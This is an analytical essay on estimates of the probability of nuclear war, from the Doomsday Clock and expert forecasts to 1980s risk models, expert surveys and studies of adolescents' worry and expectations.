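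Something similar happened in the 1980s. The directors moved the Clock from four minutes to three in 1984 and left it there until 1988. Yet by 1986 Gallup's ten-year figure had fallen in 18 of the 20 countries that Slemrod lists for both periods. Both the Clock and the Gallup figure improved after the 1987 missile treaty, but the treaty would explain that even if the Clock had no effect on public opinion.

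This evidence counts against the idea that the Clock did much to shape what people expected. A direct test would compare people's expectations just before and just after an announcement, but published tests like this are hard to find. The evidence doesn't prove that the public was right and the experts wrong. Hydrogen bombs multiplied during the later 1950s, and an expert who watched the arsenals could reasonably have stayed alarmed while the public relaxed.

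### Reading it as a signal

From the beginning, the Bulletin used the Clock to send a message. The Bulletin's first editor wanted to "frighten men into rationality", according to *What is the Doomsday Clock?* (Atkins, 2023). More recently, in the Walrus interview, the Bulletin described the Clock in milder terms, as a symbol to remind people that the fate of the world is in their hands and that they can demand better management of dangerous technologies.

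The psychologist Steven Pinker emphasized this purpose in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He noted that the minute hand was farther from midnight in the year of the missile crisis than in the far calmer 2007, and he dismissed the Clock as propaganda that tracks no objective indicator. This criticism seems right about the Clock as a measurement. It is weaker against the Clock as a warning, because a warning can be justified without an objective indicator, just as a doctor can urge a patient to stop smoking without working out the odds. In the Esquire interview, the Bulletin answered such critics by saying that the setting is a judgment by experts who work on these problems every day. That makes the setting informed, but it doesn't separate what the experts believe from what they think the public needs to hear.

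Other critics object to the content of the warning. A January 2024 commentary in UnHerd argues that governments now regard nuclear weapons so differently that their use in a conventional war is practically inconceivable, and cites Russia's restraint in Ukraine. Two years without nuclear use is weak evidence for such a strong claim. The Washington Free Beacon's *'Doomsday Clock' Will Remain Unchanged Under Biden* hints at political bias, noting that the last move away from midnight came under President Obama. The longer record doesn't support this, since six of the eight moves away from midnight came under Republican presidents, including Reagan, whom the Bulletin had harshly criticized.

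A more serious problem is that people take the warning as evidence. In 2023 *Reducing the Risks of Nuclear War*, a joint appeal by editors of medical journals around the world, described that January's move to 90 seconds as "reflecting the growing risk of nuclear war". The editors may well have been right about the risk. But if the board moves the hands partly to alarm people, a reader who raises an estimate of the danger because the hands have moved is treating the board's wish to alarm as information about the world. Laypeople seem to have made a similar mistake about pandemic influenza in 2005.

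### The Clock and the death rate

In March 2025 the Bulletin published a study by Samuel Justin Sinclair and David Silbersweig that compared the Clock's settings with American data on mortality and mental health from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Global Burden of Disease project at the University of Washington. Their hospital group's summary, Mass General Brigham's *Study Finds Relationship between Doomsday Clock and Patterns of Mortality*, reports that when the Clock was nearer midnight, more people died of Alzheimer's disease, suicide, accidents, and alcohol and drug disorders, and fewer died of cancer, HIV and diabetes. Sinclair called the work a first step with inherent limitations. Some press coverage was less careful. Smaglik (2025), in *The Doomsday Clock's Advance Toward Destruction Mirrors a Decline in Our Well-Being*, began by consoling readers who felt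 low as the Clock advanced.

A correlation coefficient measures whether two series tend to be above and below their own averages at the same times. If one series falls steadily for thirty years while another rises steadily, the first will be above its average in the early years and below it in the later ones, and the second will do the reverse. The coefficient will be close to −1 whatever the two series describe. The Clock's minutes to midnight have fallen almost steadily since 1991. Their correlation with the calendar year is about −0.94, using the year-end settings for 1991 to 2025 and the current setting for 2026. Almost anything that grew over that period, such as the number of mobile phones, will therefore appear to go with the approach of midnight.

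The causes of death in the study fit this explanation. Alzheimer's deaths rose as the population aged, and overdose deaths rose as opioids spread. HIV deaths fell after effective drugs arrived in the mid-1990s, and cancer death rates fell as fewer people smoked and treatment improved. If global danger were itself making Americans ill, we would not expect cancer death rates to fall as the danger grew.

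A long run of yearly figures also looks like more evidence than it is, because each year's value mostly repeats the last. A better test would compare changes instead of levels, for example by checking whether suicides rose faster in years when the hands moved toward midnight than in years when they didn't move. Even that test would be weak, because the hands have moved only thirteen times since 1991, and only once away from midnight. Slemrod's comparison of the Clock with American saving has the same weakness, since the hands moved only eight times in his thirty-two years of data.

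## Estimates by leaders, scientists and strategists

The Bulletin never said what chance of war a Clock setting stood for, but some people with special knowledge gave numbers. The most quoted estimate concerns the Cuban missile crisis. Theodore Sorensen, President Kennedy's special counsel, wrote in his 1965 biography of Kennedy that the odds of the Soviets going all the way to war had seemed to the president "somewhere between one out of three and even". McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, put the chance of nuclear war far lower, at up to one in a hundred, in his 1988 history *Danger and Survival*. Scouras traces both estimates to these books in *Framing the Questions*.

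Kennedy was estimating the chance of war and Bundy the chance of nuclear war, so both could be right if a war was unlikely to turn nuclear. If the chance of war was one in three and the chance of nuclear war one in a hundred, the chance that a war would turn nuclear was only 3 percent. With Kennedy's upper figure, it was 2 percent. Scouras thinks a conventional war would have been likely to escalate, and if he is right, the two estimates conflict.

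Kennedy and Bundy had lived through the same crisis, and when they made their estimates neither knew that a Soviet submarine commander had reportedly ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo. Kennedy spoke within about a year of the crisis. Bundy wrote 26 years later, when the peaceful outcome may have seemed more likely than it had at the time. Both gave their estimates after the crisis, so nobody used them to choose between a blockade and an air strike. Kennedy was describing how the danger had seemed to him, so his number may partly reflect how he felt.

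In a report on an event with Sorensen, the Harvard Gazette (2007) attributed the same range, one in three to even, to "historians", which gave the estimate more authority than it had originally.

### Snow's certainty

C. P. Snow, a British novelist who had trained as a physicist, told the American Association for the Advancement of Science in December 1960 that without a nuclear test agreement, the arms race would speed up and China and several other states would have bombs within six years. He called it a certainty that some of those bombs would then go off, through accident, folly or madness, within ten years at most. The alternative he described was for governments to agree to restrict nuclear arms, beginning with a halt to testing, and to accept the risks of doing so.

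A single accidental explosion would have proved Snow right, though people often remember the speech as a prediction of nuclear war. The prediction was also conditional, and the condition was only partly met. The superpowers' combined stock of warheads nearly doubled during the 1960s, and China tested a bomb in 1964. But the 1963 treaty banned tests above ground, though they continued underground, and far fewer states acquired weapons than Snow had feared.

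Strictly, then, the forecast lapsed in 1963, but it should still be judged against what happened, because Snow's argument did not really depend on a treaty. He argued statistically that if enough states make enough bombs, some will explode. By 1970 there were many more bombs, and none had gone off except in tests. The accident that came closest to what Snow predicted may have been at Palomares in Spain in 1966, when an American bomber broke up in the air and the conventional explosive in two of its hydrogen bombs detonated on the ground without setting off a nuclear explosion. Such accidents make Snow's worry reasonable but don't justify the word "certainty".

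Snow used the word to urge scientists to support an agreement that he admitted was risky. Any risk is worth taking to avoid certain disaster, but if he had put the danger at 30 percent, he would have had to argue about which risk was greater.

Prominent figures also issued warnings around 1980, but numerical estimates from them are hard to find. Humphrey (1982), a British psychologist, quoted three of them. Lord Mountbatten, a former head of Britain's armed forces, thought the world stood on the brink of "the final abyss". The scientist Lord Zuckerman called the world more perilous than ever before, and George Kennan, a former ambassador to Moscow, compared the powers piling up weapons to lemmings heading for the sea. All three plainly thought the danger was serious, but their words are consistent with a chance of war of either 2 or 20 percent a year.

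### How the models of the 1980s reached their numbers

Analysts who wanted a number tried to calculate one from the chances of the separate events that could lead to war. False alarms were an obvious place to start. NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, had six between 1978 and 1980. They revived interest in accidental war, according to *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, a Naval Postgraduate School thesis (Marsh, 1985).

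Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, combined NORAD's data with the assumption that in a serious crisis both superpowers would adopt "launch on warning", firing their missiles when their sensors reported an attack instead of waiting for the first explosions. They concluded that a lengthy crisis would then have about a 50 percent chance of producing a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack.

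Suppose a lengthy crisis lasts thirty days and such alarms arrive at random at an average rate of λ per day. The chance of getting through t days without one is e^(−λt). Setting this to 0.5 for t = 30 gives λ = 0.023, or one alarm about every 43 days. At that rate, the chance of at least one alarm during the thirteen days of the Cuban crisis would be 26 percent.

In peacetime this rate would mean about eight such alarms a year, all harmless as long as nobody launches on warning. So the false-alarm data alone don't make war likely. Turning the 50 percent into an annual hazard takes two more inputs:

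annual hazard ≈ (lengthy crises per year) × (chance that launch on warning is in force) × 0.5

With one such crisis every 25 years and a 10 percent chance of the policy, the hazard is 0.2 percent a year. With a crisis every ten years and a 50 percent chance of the policy, it is 2.5 percent. Both pairs of inputs are invented, though neither is absurd. The results differ more than twelvefold even though they use the same data on false alarms. Both calculations also assume that peacetime alarm rates hold in a crisis and that leaders would fire.

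Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, later built a fuller model along these lines that also estimates how often crises occur. They explain in the appendix that in a crisis, a positive signal from one type of sensor would be enough for a high-confidence warning. They therefore followed Wallace and colleagues in counting an unresolved alarm during a crisis as a sign of attack.

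A second kind of model used no data on alarms at all. Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues (1989), in *The Probability of Nuclear War*, assumed a starting probability of war and a factor by which it shrinks every year. Call the first year's chance p and the factor r. The chance that war ever happens is then

P = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − pr)(1 − pr²)(1 − pr³)…

If the chance of war starts at 2 percent a year and falls by a twentieth each year (p = 0.02, r = 0.95), the chance over all future time, P, is about 33 percent. P is 18 percent if the yearly chance falls by a tenth each year instead, and 87 percent if it falls by only a hundredth. If the yearly chance never falls, war is eventually certain, however small the starting chance.

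War is also certain if the yearly reductions fade at a constant rate. Suppose the first cut is 5 percent and each later cut is a tenth smaller than the one before. The annual chance then levels off at about 1.2 percent instead of approaching zero, and a steady 1.2 percent eventually produces a war. The mathematics is sound, but both inputs are guesses, so the model can't be used to estimate how likely war is. It is useful for showing that steady progress matters more than the starting level.

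Later analysts started from the historical record. In 2008 Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer known for his work on cryptography, estimated a 0.2 to 1 percent chance each year that a future crisis like the one over Cuba would lead to the use of at least one nuclear weapon. Over fifty years, the chance would be 10 to 39 percent. Hellman argues in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that even an estimate accurate only to within a factor of ten could help the debate. He was also campaigning for serious study of the problem, and proposed that leading scientific and engineering bodies take it up.

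In *What Are the Odds*, Lundgren (2013) put the chance of nuclear war over the previous 66 years at more than 50 percent, or at least 1 percent a year, the top of Hellman's range. Lundgren considered three routes to war: a crisis, an accident or misperception, and a conventional war that escalated. A more detailed model needs more inputs that nobody has measured. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett distinguished fourteen scenarios in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* but declined to give a total.

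### Asking the specialists

No survey from the 1980s seems to have asked nuclear experts for the chance of nuclear war. The psychologist Philip Tetlock came close in 1988, when he asked a small group which countries would acquire nuclear weapons. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) implies that he also asked about war that year. But *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) makes clear that he added that question only in 1997.

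That year, eleven specialists in nuclear weapons and 23 other well-informed people gave the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Their average answers were:

| Window | Experts | Experts, per year | Others | Others, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 0.5% | 13% | 1.4% |
| 25 years | 11% | 0.5% | 18% | 0.8% |
| 50 years | 29% | 0.7% | 30% | 0.7% |
| 100 years | 40% | 0.5% | 42% | 0.5% |

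The experts' answers fit a roughly constant annual risk. The other group's answers imply an annual risk that falls as the period gets longer, either because they thought the near future was especially dangerous or because they didn't adjust their answers enough for the longer periods. The samples are tiny, though, and the scale allowed only multiples of 10 percent. An average of 5 percent among eleven people could mean that about half marked 10 percent and the rest marked zero.

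People who considered deterrence fragile gave higher chances of war, with a correlation of 0.55 for the ten-year window and 0.77 for the hundred-year one. They also counted more times when the Cold War had nearly turned nuclear. This suggests that people based their estimates on a theory of how nuclear rivals behave, though fearful people might also be more easily convinced that deterrence is fragile.

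In 2005 the office of Senator Richard Lugar, chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, asked proliferation and security experts to estimate the chance of an attack involving a nuclear explosion anywhere in the world within ten years. The mean of the 79 answers was 29 percent and the median was 20 percent. Scouras notes that the answers ranged from 0 to 100 percent, with a standard deviation of about 26 points and an odd peak between 50 and 59 percent. Perhaps some of these experts, like members of the public, said "fifty-fifty" because they had no idea. Scouras also notes that individual judgments about nuclear war and nuclear terrorism cluster around 1 percent and 50 percent. In 2004 William Perry, a former defense secretary, put the chance of a terrorist nuclear explosion within a decade at 50 percent, while the physicist David Albright put it at less than 1 percent the next year.

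Lugar's survey had a political purpose. CBS News reported that the survey recommended more spending on preventing proliferation, and that almost four-fifths of the experts thought their country was spending too little. Others also changed the meaning of its main number when they repeated it. An academic paper, in a passage reproduced by Johns Hopkins APL (2024), presents the 29 percent as the chance of a nuclear attack on the United States.

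Williams and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute ran the most careful survey so far. In 2024 they asked 110 nuclear experts, 41 superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the public to estimate the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045. The experts and superforecasters typically spent nine hours on this survey and a follow-up, and wrote out their reasons.

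| Group | Median | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 5% | 1% to 18.5% |
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.15% to 2.3% |
| Public | 10% | 1% to 35% |

The experts disagreed with each other far more than their median differed from the public's. A quarter of them gave 1 percent or less and another quarter gave 18.5 percent or more. Experts and superforecasters did not differ significantly in their views on deterrence, so those views don't obviously explain the gap between the two groups. There is also little sign that experts exaggerated the danger in their own field. When Williams and colleagues asked where a catastrophe would most likely start, only Korea specialists gave their own region a significantly higher share than other experts did.

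The surveys disagree partly because they cover different events. Lugar's median is equivalent to 2.2 percent a year for any nuclear attack, the 1997 experts gave around 0.5 percent for use in combat, and the 2024 experts gave about 0.2 percent for 10 million deaths. The estimates fall as the event gets bigger, as they should. The superforecasters' answers are harder to explain. In a 2022 tournament, 88 of them gave a median of 1.8 percent to nuclear weapons killing at least a tenth of humanity, or some 800 million people, by 2050. The superforecasters surveyed in 2024 gave only 1 percent to 10 million deaths by 2045. Superforecasters may have been more worried in 2022, the year Russia invaded Ukraine, or they may have paid little attention to the number of dead.

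More recent surveys mostly ask experts what they expect rather than how probable it is. In autumn 2025, 20 of 25 foreign policy experts told Ukraine's Democratic Initiatives Foundation that Russian nuclear use against Ukraine was unlikely or impossible. That November and December, the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, surveyed 447 strategists and forecasters from 72 countries. *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) reports that 22 percent expected a state or terrorist group to use nuclear weapons within ten years, while more than 40 percent expected another world war. So at least 18 percent of respondents expected a world war but no nuclear use, a combination that most Americans thought improbable during the Cold War.

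## What students and children expected, 1975 to 1987

If high estimates of the chance of nuclear war simply expressed dread, the people who worried most should have given the highest estimates. Checking this requires asking the same people separately how much they worried about nuclear war and whether they expected it. In the 1980s much of that evidence came from teenagers. The best of it came from Monitoring the Future, a survey of American high school seniors that the University of Michigan has run every year since 1975.

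### The high school seniors

Jerald Bachman, one of the survey's directors, published results for the classes of 1976 to 1982. In *Children's and Adolescents' Perceptions of the Threat of Nuclear War*, Beardslee (1986) rates them the best evidence on the subject because the sampling was careful. Each spring the researchers drew a three-stage random sample of about 130 public and private schools in 48 states. Each year 77 to 85 percent of the selected students took part, for a total of between 16,662 and 18,924 students.

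Students said how often they worried about national problems, including the chance of nuclear war. They also said whether they agreed that nuclear or biological annihilation "will probably be the fate of all mankind within my ...".

| Answer | 1976 (%) | 1982 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Boys who never worried about nuclear war | 19.9 | 4.6 |
| Boys who often worried about it | 7.2 | 31.2 |
| Boys who agreed or mostly agreed about annihilation | 23.1 | 35.3 |
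| Girls who agreed or mostly agreed about annihilation | 20.2 | 36.0 |

Worry rose about as sharply among girls as among boys. It grew much faster than the expectation of annihilation. Among boys, the share who often worried rose more than fourfold, while the share who expected annihilation rose by about half. The comparison is rough because the two questions had different answer choices.

The statement about annihilation is more extreme than anything in Gallup's polls of adults, since a person can expect a nuclear war without expecting it to kill everyone. But it also covered a long period, so an eighteen-year-old with 55 years left to live who thought annihilation just more likely than not was putting the risk at about 1.3 percent a year. Many students may have had a distant danger in mind. Bachman and Greg Diamond followed the answers over ten years in *High school seniors and the nuclear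 threat 1975-1984*, and concluded that young people had tended to decide that nuclear war was not an imminent problem, rather than become fatalistic about it. This can only be a general tendency, because more than a third of the class of 1982 had agreed with a very fatalistic statement.

### Questions that gave the subject away

Most of the other early evidence was weaker. Beardslee and John Mack, both psychiatrists at Harvard, gave questionnaires to 1,143 high school students in three cities between 1978 and 1980. In the 1980 group, most thought a nuclear war possible and a substantial minority thought it likely. But the whole questionnaire was about nuclear matters. One question, "What effects has the threat of nuclear war had on you?", implied that there were some, so even a student who had hardly thought about the bomb had to find something to say. Beardslee concedes that the students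 knew what interested the researchers and that this may have affected their answers.

The researchers' politics made critics more suspicious. When a House committee held a hearing on children's fears in September 1983, Education Week (1983) quoted a sixteen-year-old from Oakland, Ursell Austin, who said she thought about the bomb "just about every day". Mack told Congress that year that such worry had grown since 1975. The Harvard Crimson (1984) objected that psychiatrists were using preliminary findings to win support for a freeze on nuclear weapons. Commentary's *The Scandal of Peace Education* was harsher, dismissing most of the surveys as amateur work and arguing that adults easily pass their fears on to children. It pointed to a teaching guide that urged teachers to admit their own fear of nuclear war in class. The researchers did have a political motive. *'Wars Begin in the Minds of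 Men'* (Michaels, 2022), a history of the psychiatrists' work, describes them as spreading their findings as a contribution to the antinuclear movement.

None of this makes the findings wrong, but the wording of the questions matters. A fairer test is to ask about the future without mentioning war. Escalona (1964) did this in the early 1960s with 311 children aged 10 to 17 from poor, middle-class and wealthy backgrounds, and 70 percent brought up war and peace themselves. In 1983 and 1984, Daniel Offer and colleagues asked 356 high school juniors in the Chicago area about the problems facing the world, and only about a fifth mentioned nuclear war or nuclear energy.

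A Scandinavian survey shows how much a form can steer people's answers. For *Scandinavian Youth View the Future*, Raundalen and Finnoy (1986) had 3,000 Norwegians and 1,000 Swedes aged 12 to 19 rank ten future problems, comment on the most threatening and say what they thought about the nuclear bomb. In the first 1,800 responses, 53 percent ranked nuclear weapons first, and about half of the students said that one or more of the threats would destroy the world in their lifetime. The researchers admit that they designed the form to focus on problems and expected it to bring out thoughts of nuclear war. Some school authorities refused to allow the survey in their schools.

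### Coles's objection

The best-known critic was Robert Coles, another Harvard psychiatrist. He told an audience at Los Alamos in the summer of 1984 that his colleagues were accepting what children said about their fear after quick interviews, sometimes on the morning after a television drama about nuclear war. Coles had interviewed about 100 children 25 to 30 times each, and another 200 about five times each. He concluded that it was mainly well-off children who worried seriously about the bomb, especially those whose parents belonged to the antinuclear movement. Black children in Roxbury, a poor part of Boston, talked to him about drugs, drink and a future without work.

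Mack and Beardslee accepted part of this. They had already written that their questionnaire could not show how much nuclear war mattered to young people compared with other problems. But Beardslee rejected the claim about class and complained that Coles's published account does not explain how he chose the children or how many he left out. In the 1982 Michigan survey, 46 percent of black seniors expected annihilation in their lifetime, compared with 34 percent of white seniors, and students who did not plan to go to college were consistently more pessimistic than those who did.

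These figures measure expectation, but Coles was talking about worry. A teenager in Roxbury could well have expected the world to end in a nuclear war and still have worried far more about finding a job. Beardslee's better evidence is that the Michigan surveys showed few class differences in worry either. In Toronto, students who felt afraid of nuclear war almost every day came on average from lower-status families than other students. Coles was probably wrong about class, but he asked a good question about how much nuclear war mattered relative to other worries, and some researchers had already designed surveys to answer it.

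### Surveys that hid the question

In May 1983 John Goldenring and Ronald Doctor surveyed 913 students in and around San Jose and Los Angeles, most of them from middle- and lower-income families. The students rated twenty possible worries on a four-step scale. A parent's death ranked first, bad grades second and nuclear war third. When students picked their five greatest worries, nuclear war moved up to second.

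The disguise kept the survey's subject from biasing the students' ranking, but probably not their forecasts, because Goldenring and Doctor asked directly about nuclear war later in the form, when the subject was obvious. More than half of the students thought that the United States and the Soviet Union would fight a nuclear war in their lifetime.

Researchers in Sweden and Toronto also asked about nuclear war along with other concerns. In Finland, Tytti Solantaus and colleagues included their questions in a postal survey about health habits, which 81 percent of the young people returned. The table lists these studies with two opinion polls, all as Beardslee reports them.

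| Survey | Sample | Worry or fear | Expected nuclear war in their lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, 1983 | 913, aged 11–19 | 58% worried or very worried | More than half |
| Sweden | 917, aged 13–15 | 42% named it their greatest worry | 26% (definitely or probably) |
| Finland | 6,851, aged 12–18 | 81% listed war among their three main fears | Not given |
| Toronto, 1984 | Over 1,000, grades 9–13 | 51% listed war and peace among their three main worries | Not given |
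| Britain, 1983 | Representative sample, aged 15–18 | Not given | 52% (extremely or quite likely) |
| United States (Gallup), 1984 | 514, aged 13–18 | Not given | 66% (51% somewhat likely, 15% very likely) |

Leading questions are unlikely to explain the Finnish result, because the young people named their fears in their own words in a survey mostly about exercise, school and health. But the result covers fear of war in general, and it doesn't show how likely they thought war was.

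Sweden and California are a more useful comparison, because the Swedish researchers, Holmborg and Bergstrom, adapted the Californian questionnaire. Nuclear war ranked first among the Swedish students' worries and third among the Californians', but the Swedes were only about half as likely to expect one. The Swedish students were younger on average, and translation could have changed the meaning of some answers. Still, Gallup's polls of 1981 to 1984 found a similar gap in expectation between Swedish and American adults. Teenagers may have picked up their forecasts from the same news and conversations as their parents, regardless of how they felt about the bomb.

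There is also some evidence that teenagers thought about what they were predicting. *Adolescents and nuclear arms issues* reports a survey of 10,720 high school students in New Jersey. Half expected a major nuclear blast, a quarter expected a nuclear war involving the United States, and a fifth expected to die in a nuclear blast. Most also believed that a major nuclear war would destroy the country. The shares fall as the event becomes more specific, and the last two fit together well if most of the students who expected a war involving the United States thought it would kill them. Students who were only expressing horror would have had little reason to distinguish between these events. The answers also hardly varied with economic background, which is more evidence against Coles.

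### Soviet children

In 1983 Eric Chivian and colleagues used a questionnaire much like the Californian one at two summer camps of the Pioneers, the official Soviet children's organization. One camp was for the children of airport workers, and the other was for children chosen for their schoolwork, sport or good citizenship. The team interviewed about 50 children, and 293 filled in the questionnaire.

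Nuclear war was the Soviet children's greatest worry, and almost 90 percent found the prospect disturbing or very disturbing. They were more pessimistic than American children about surviving a nuclear war, but more confident that one would not happen in their lifetime. Three quarters felt positive about the chance of preventing one, compared with a quarter of the Americans.

Soviet children worried more about nuclear war than American children but thought it less likely, which suggests that a stated probability is not just worry in the form of a number. A simple explanation is that a child who expects nobody to survive a war has more to fear from a small chance of one than a child who expects to live through it. Soviet families also talked about nuclear war more than American families did, and memories of the Second World War, which killed over twenty million Soviet citizens, may have made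 war easier to picture.

But some of the optimistic children may have been repeating what they had learned about their country's efforts for peace. Virtually all of them had taken part in official peace education, and they were answering foreign visitors at a state-run camp. The campers were also a poor sample of Soviet youth. The comparison is therefore good evidence that people can worry greatly about war and still say it is unlikely, but much weaker evidence of what Soviet children privately believed.

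### Concern and despair

Diamond and Bachman found a similar separation within one country, using far better data. In *Nuclear Despair and Nuclear Concern among U.S. High School Seniors* they combined items from the Michigan surveys into two measures: nuclear concern, which mainly reflects how often a student worries about nuclear war, and nuclear despair, which reflects the belief that annihilation is likely and doubt that the human race will survive.

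The correlation between the two was very low, so how often a senior worried about nuclear war was almost no guide to whether that senior expected annihilation. Concerned students were more likely to be interested in government, to worry about other social issues and to believe that their own political action could make a difference. They also tended to oppose unilateral disarmament, so they were not simply young supporters of the peace movement. Despairing students were more likely to have low self-esteem, feel politically alienated, act out and show signs of poor mental health. Powell (2023), in *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter*, quotes Diamond and Bachman's description of despairing seniors as more likely to feel worthless and dissatisfied with life.

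Crude survey items probably aren't the whole explanation. Careless answers weaken any correlation and can hide a real connection, but the same measures still correlated with self-esteem and interest in politics. Goldenring and Doctor's Californian results support this, since their most worried students were better adjusted than the others and more hopeful that nuclear war could be prevented.

Worry and expectation both rose a lot between 1976 and 1982, even though they were almost unrelated among students in the same year. This could happen if worsening relations with the Soviet Union made every senior worry a little more and think annihilation a little more likely. Both averages would rise, but the worriers in each class would still be no more likely than their classmates to expect annihilation. So even if worry and expectation rise together in national polls, worry isn't necessarily pushing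 the estimates up.

The claim that a high stated probability simply expresses worry looks false for these students, but their feelings may still have shaped their forecasts. Those who expected annihilation were unhappier in general, and may have been expressing a low opinion of life and of the future rather than fear of nuclear weapons. That would be a lasting form of the mood effect that Johnson and Tversky found.

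The connection could also run the other way, since a teenager who expects the world to end has a reason to be miserable and to lose interest in politics. Or hard circumstances could cause both the unhappiness and the pessimism, which might partly explain why black seniors expected annihilation more often than white ones. Researchers would have had to follow the same students for years to find out, and Beardslee was still calling for such studies in 1986. General unhappiness is a poor explanation for the rise after 1976. American seniors would have had to become much unhappier in six years, whereas relations between the superpowers clearly did get worse.

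## Numbness, indifference or vigilance: the dispute of the 1980s

Adults' feelings about nuclear war also didn't match their beliefs, and in the 1980s psychologists argued about why. Fiske reasoned in 1986 that, since most people did not expect to survive a nuclear war, the Pittsburgh estimate meant that they gave themselves about one chance in three of dying in one. Yet most adults, she noted, seldom thought or worried about it. About 77 percent favored a mutual freeze on nuclear weapons, but most did not write to their representatives, give money to a campaign or sign a petition.

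Fiske's comparison with a friend who has cancer makes this calm look stranger than it is. A cancer patient usually learns the outcome within a few years, whereas the people in Pittsburgh were estimating a risk over the rest of their lives. Their estimate works out to about 1 percent a year, roughly the chance that a 55-year-old American will die within a year. Most 55-year-olds do not dwell on death every day. The two risks are not equal, because nuclear war would also kill their children and neighbors, but a person could sincerely believe in a risk of that size and still go a week without worrying about it.

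### A fear that people do not feel

Robert Jay Lifton, a psychiatrist who had interviewed survivors of the Hiroshima bombing, thought Americans were afraid but had blocked the fear because the threat was unbearable. He called this psychic numbing. *Scared stiff* (1986), a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article for peace activists, built its advice on his idea. It argued that most people were neither apathetic nor terrified but were working hard at not caring, which left them no energy to act. It therefore advised activists to stop giving "bombing runs", their name for speeches describing what a warhead would do to the listeners' own town, because more fear would deepen the numbness.

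Writers on numbing and denial disagreed about what people were blocking, which affects how to interpret a poll. Grossmark (1990) reviewed their theories in *Psychological responses to nuclear war*. Salguero thought that people pretended nuclear war could not happen, in which case the probabilities they stated were lower than what they believed deep down. The psychoanalyst Hanna Segal thought that people kept the knowledge but stripped it of emotional meaning. If so, they could be sincere about the probability they stated, and their calm would not be a sign of disbelief. An average estimate of one in three fits Segal's theory better, since someone pretending that war cannot happen would be unlikely to give it such high odds. In both theories, people have stopped feeling dread, so their estimates don't express it.

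The theory is hard to test, because its supporters could count both worry and calm as evidence for it. When surveys found that adolescents reported relatively little fear, Doctor and Goldenring, who had run the Californian survey, suggested that the fear was mainly unconscious. Grossmark objects that treating low reported fear as denial is too simple and partly circular. To be refutable, the theory has to predict something else about calm people, for example that they will take in less of what they read about nuclear war, or withdraw further when somebody frightens them.

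M. D. Newcomb of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to measure denial with a questionnaire. People scored high if they thought a nuclear war was survivable and did not worry about one. High scorers tended to favor nuclear weapons and to report less concern about nuclear war and less fear for the future. The link with low concern is almost automatic, because not worrying raises the score. A survivalist who expected a war and had prepared for it would also count as a denier. Rabow, Hernandez and Newcombe (1990), in *Nuclear Fears and Concerns among College Students*, gave the questionnaire to 288 students in the United States, Britain and Sweden. The answers grouped together in much the same way in all three countries, which suggests that the questionnaire measures something consistent but doesn't show that it is denial.

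Other researchers used different measures. *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons* (Kause, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) describes one scale that counted excessive optimism about humanity's ability to deal with the weapons as denial. On another, people reported whether they discussed or blocked their feelings about nuclear war. The first scale could classify someone who was simply too optimistic as a person denying their fear. The second relies on people to report a process that, according to the theory, they may not notice.

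Grossmark ran a better test, randomly assigning students to read the same abstract poem under one of five titles, "Nuclear War", "War", "Death", "Car Crash" or "Thoughts on Life". The title also recurred in the poem, but nothing else differed. Students who read any of the four grim versions remembered less of the poem than those who read "Thoughts on Life", so if forgetting is a sign of numbing, reading about a car crash numbs people too. Grossmark also measured how unsure students were of their own mood. On this measure, the nuclear group seemed more numb than the death and car-crash groups, but less numb than the war group and even the "Thoughts on Life" group. He concluded that the results did not clearly support Lifton.

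Lifton's supporters could fairly reply that a poem is too weak to reproduce a condition that builds up over years. They could also say that all the students were already numb when they arrived, but then no experiment of this kind could count against the theory.

Evidence on frightening messages was harder to reconcile with the numbing account. A famous 1953 experiment had found that a mild talk did more to make ninth graders brush their teeth than a frightening one about oral cancer. But two later reviews, both acknowledged in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article, had found that stronger appeals to fear changed attitudes and behavior more. The article's explanation was that nearly all these studies used audiences with little fear to begin with, whereas people facing nuclear war were already too frightened. Stronger appeals may well fail with terrified audiences, but the two sides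 disagreed about whether the public was terrified. In an experiment on nuclear arms, described in the University of Connecticut dissertation *Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war*, arousing fear increased activism among women and reduced it among men, which did not clearly support either side.

Questionnaires on how people coped also gave mixed support for numbing. In *The possibility of nuclear war*, a study of 67 women and 49 men with more education than average, people who distanced themselves from the threat reported less distress, as expected if numbing works. But people who tried to escape or avoid the problem reported more distress, contrary to the study's hypothesis. Perhaps frightened people try to put the bomb out of their minds and fail. People who trusted political leaders were also less distressed, but they may have thought that somebody competent was dealing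 with the danger.

Numbing also does not easily explain changes over time. Boyer describes several cycles of activism and apparent passivity in Americans' response to nuclear weapons. A defense that everyone has used since 1945 cannot by itself explain why millions joined the campaign for a freeze in 1982 and why many had dropped out by 1985. The Bulletin article attributes the surge to the credible hope that the freeze offered. That is plausible, but people who had never been numb could also have joined because they finally had something useful to do.

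### Nothing hidden

Fiske preferred the simpler explanation that most people were not hiding anything. They knew that nuclear war would be terrible and said so when an interviewer asked, but otherwise they had other things to think about. *People's Reactions to Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1987) added that citizens responded to most political issues this way, so it was not surprising that people with such grim beliefs lived quietly.

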